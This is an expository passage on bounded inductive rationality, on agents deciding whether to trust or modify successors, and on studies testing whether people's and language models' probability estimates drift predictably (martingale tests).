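Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, deal with actions directly. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

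- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. That is, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and the rewards must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent could meet the first condition alone by always estimating zero, but coverage rules this out. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a known sum and a payoff equal to a far-off binary digit of π, which it can't calculate in time. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, tests of this hypothesis will earn 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and its estimates must rise to at least 0.49. Another hypothesis recommends the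 known sum and promises that amount, so the estimates must also be at least as high as the known sum. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must earn what it estimates, which means taking the digit when the known sum is below 0.5 and the known sum when it is above.

The theory also handles a problem that an agent with unlimited reasoning power cannot solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it would choose, and would then prefer the other one. A bounded rational inductive agent learns that it gets nothing whenever it chooses the second option, and comes to choose the first almost every time.

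Oesterheld and colleagues build their agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid their promises for the right to make each decision, but none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The proofs use both ends of the reward scale:

- Since rewards are never negative and no hypothesis can bid more than it has, wealth never falls below zero. The agent's total overestimation therefore can't exceed the total of the allowances. With the example above, that total is about 12 after 1,000 rounds and 24 after a million, so the average overestimate is at most 0.012 and then 0.00002.
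- Since promises never exceed 1, a hypothesis that has saved up a wealth of 1 can afford any promise. The agent can't then go on rejecting it without a test. If promises had no limit, no amount of savings would be enough.

With the same allowances, the tenth hypothesis would have to wait about 10^43 rounds to accumulate a wealth of 1 if it won no auctions. Other allowances are possible, but the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit.

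The no-overestimation condition is weaker than the martingale condition because it allows the agent's estimates to stay too low forever, but it is also stronger because it compares estimates with rewards instead of with later estimates. The agents that each trusted the next to press a button could keep a false forecast at 1 indefinitely, since each forecast agreed with the one after it. An agent that estimates 1 and receives 0 in every round violates the no-overestimation condition.

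### Leaving a successor unchanged

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to continue its work, can also choose what its successor will be like. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about this "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge. The basic difficulty, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) announcing their paper, is that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The original agent therefore has to judge its successor in more abstract terms. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe the search aimed at winning.

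In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a successor if it would not want to modify that successor. In ordinary decision problems, the conditions of Good's theorem are enough for trust. If the successor shares the agent's utility function, updates by conditioning on true evidence, and picks the best available action, no modification can raise expected utility.

Demski and colleagues discuss two problems in which an agent satisfies the martingale condition but still wants to change its successor. In one, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After heads, however, paying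 only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on the coin will refuse.

The agent's estimates are correct. If it is going to pay, its estimate moves from 45 to −10 or 100, and if it is going to refuse, its estimate stays at 0. Both sequences are martingales. The agent trusts its later self's beliefs completely, but it would still like to modify that self to make it pay.

In the other problem, an agent chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. Two green choices earn the agent $10, two red ones earn it $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability above 2/3, red has the higher expected payoff. It may therefore choose red twice and collect $5, as it expected. Its estimates don't drift, but it would earn $5 more by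 reprogramming itself to choose green.

Demski and colleagues look for agents that avoid such regrets. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have committed to before it observed anything. They prove that a version that chooses a complete policy in a single step never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one and so has the same expected utility.

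Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to rely on a decision it can't predict. They also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule. They prove a similar theorem for this agent, but with much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one response, and the agent must be certain that choices which are best one at a time are also best together, which rules out the red and green buttons. The agent must also expect its later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as the best choice it could name now. They compare this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this last assumption almost violates the requirement to trust a successor without predicting it.

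None of these proofs assumes that utility is bounded. But they do assume that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so the expectations must exist and some option must be best. The button that pays 1 − 1/t fails the second requirement even though its payments are bounded.

The theorems also assume that the agent can reason accurately about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues would like to replace this assumption with something like logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent that acted on them would commit itself to beliefs it had not yet thought through.

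### Tests on people and language models

Augenblick and Rabin tested real forecasters by checking whether the squared movement in their probabilities matched the fall in uncertainty. A forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5 has 0.18 of squared movement and no fall in uncertainty. One such series is weak evidence, but many suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news and then reverses the change. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to individual forecasters, a statistical program that predicts baseball games and a betting market, and found that the individuals' probabilities moved too much.

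Language models are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can run the same model many times from the same starting point. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, examined how models learn from examples in a prompt. They gave a model data such as the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it generate more. A consistent learner's predictions may change as it reads the tosses it generated, but they should not change on average, because those tosses carry no new information about the coin.

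The models, which included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT up to GPT-4, mostly passed when they generated 25 more tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. More models drifted when they generated 100. In a test with numbers from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test in which they invented patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian.

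Falck and colleagues point out that even a rare lapse becomes likely over a long sequence. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track at each toss, its chance of doing so at least once is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. They therefore kept the runs fairly short and removed outliers. Failures in short runs are better evidence that the models learn in a different way, because failures in long runs may partly come from lapses.

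Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same question repeatedly with all its earlier answers in the context, and calculated its exact probability for each option at every step. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then became stable. When they started the prompt with five independently drawn answers, most of the early drift disappeared. Training models with a penalty for drift also reduced the drift, without making the answers less accurate.

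Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages don't prove that the sequence is a martingale. For example, a model might start with A or B at random and then alternate. Its average probability of answering A would be 0.5 at every step, although anyone who had seen one answer could predict the next. They also suggest that the stability may come partly from the model's tendency to agree with its own earlier answers. This tendency can keep answers stable even when they are wrong.

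*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' beliefs shift in predictable directions during step-by-step reasoning. The tasks were forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each model's reasoning supported a given answer at each stage. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in this rating from its starting value. It should be zero for a consistent reasoner. A positive score means that high ratings tend to rise and low ones to fall, so reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial belief.

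Of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, 51 had a positive score. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for disputed opinions. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 0.50 apart will be 0.55 apart on average after one step. Asking for critical thinking in the prompt made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none was significantly different from zero.

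Higher scores went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean squared error, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The forecasts' error was slightly below 0.25 when the score was near zero, and above it when the score was about 0.04. The study did not establish the same link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study did not systematically examine models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

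A model can get a positive score even if it reasons consistently, because the test measures drift over real questions, while the martingale property only rules out drift under the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a consistent reasoner gives a probability of 0.7 to events of a kind that happen 90% of the time, and 0.3 to events of a kind that happen 10% of the time. As it uncovers good evidence, its high estimates will tend to rise and its low ones to fall because its starting estimates were too cautious, even though it updates correctly. The tests by Falck and Kim and their colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they compare a model's predictions with what the same model goes on to generate.

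The ratings could also produce a positive score. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models and two people, but they measure how confident a text sounds. If a text opens with cautious phrases and ends with a firm conclusion, the model's belief will seem to strengthen even if it never changed. Random errors in the first rating can't explain the result, because a rating that is too high by accident will usually be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope down.

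A score of zero would prove even less. A model that never changed its first answer would score zero, however bad that answer was. A model that raised every probability by 0.1 as it reasoned would also score zero, even though its next estimate would be predictable. This is because the slope measures only whether the change depends on the starting belief.
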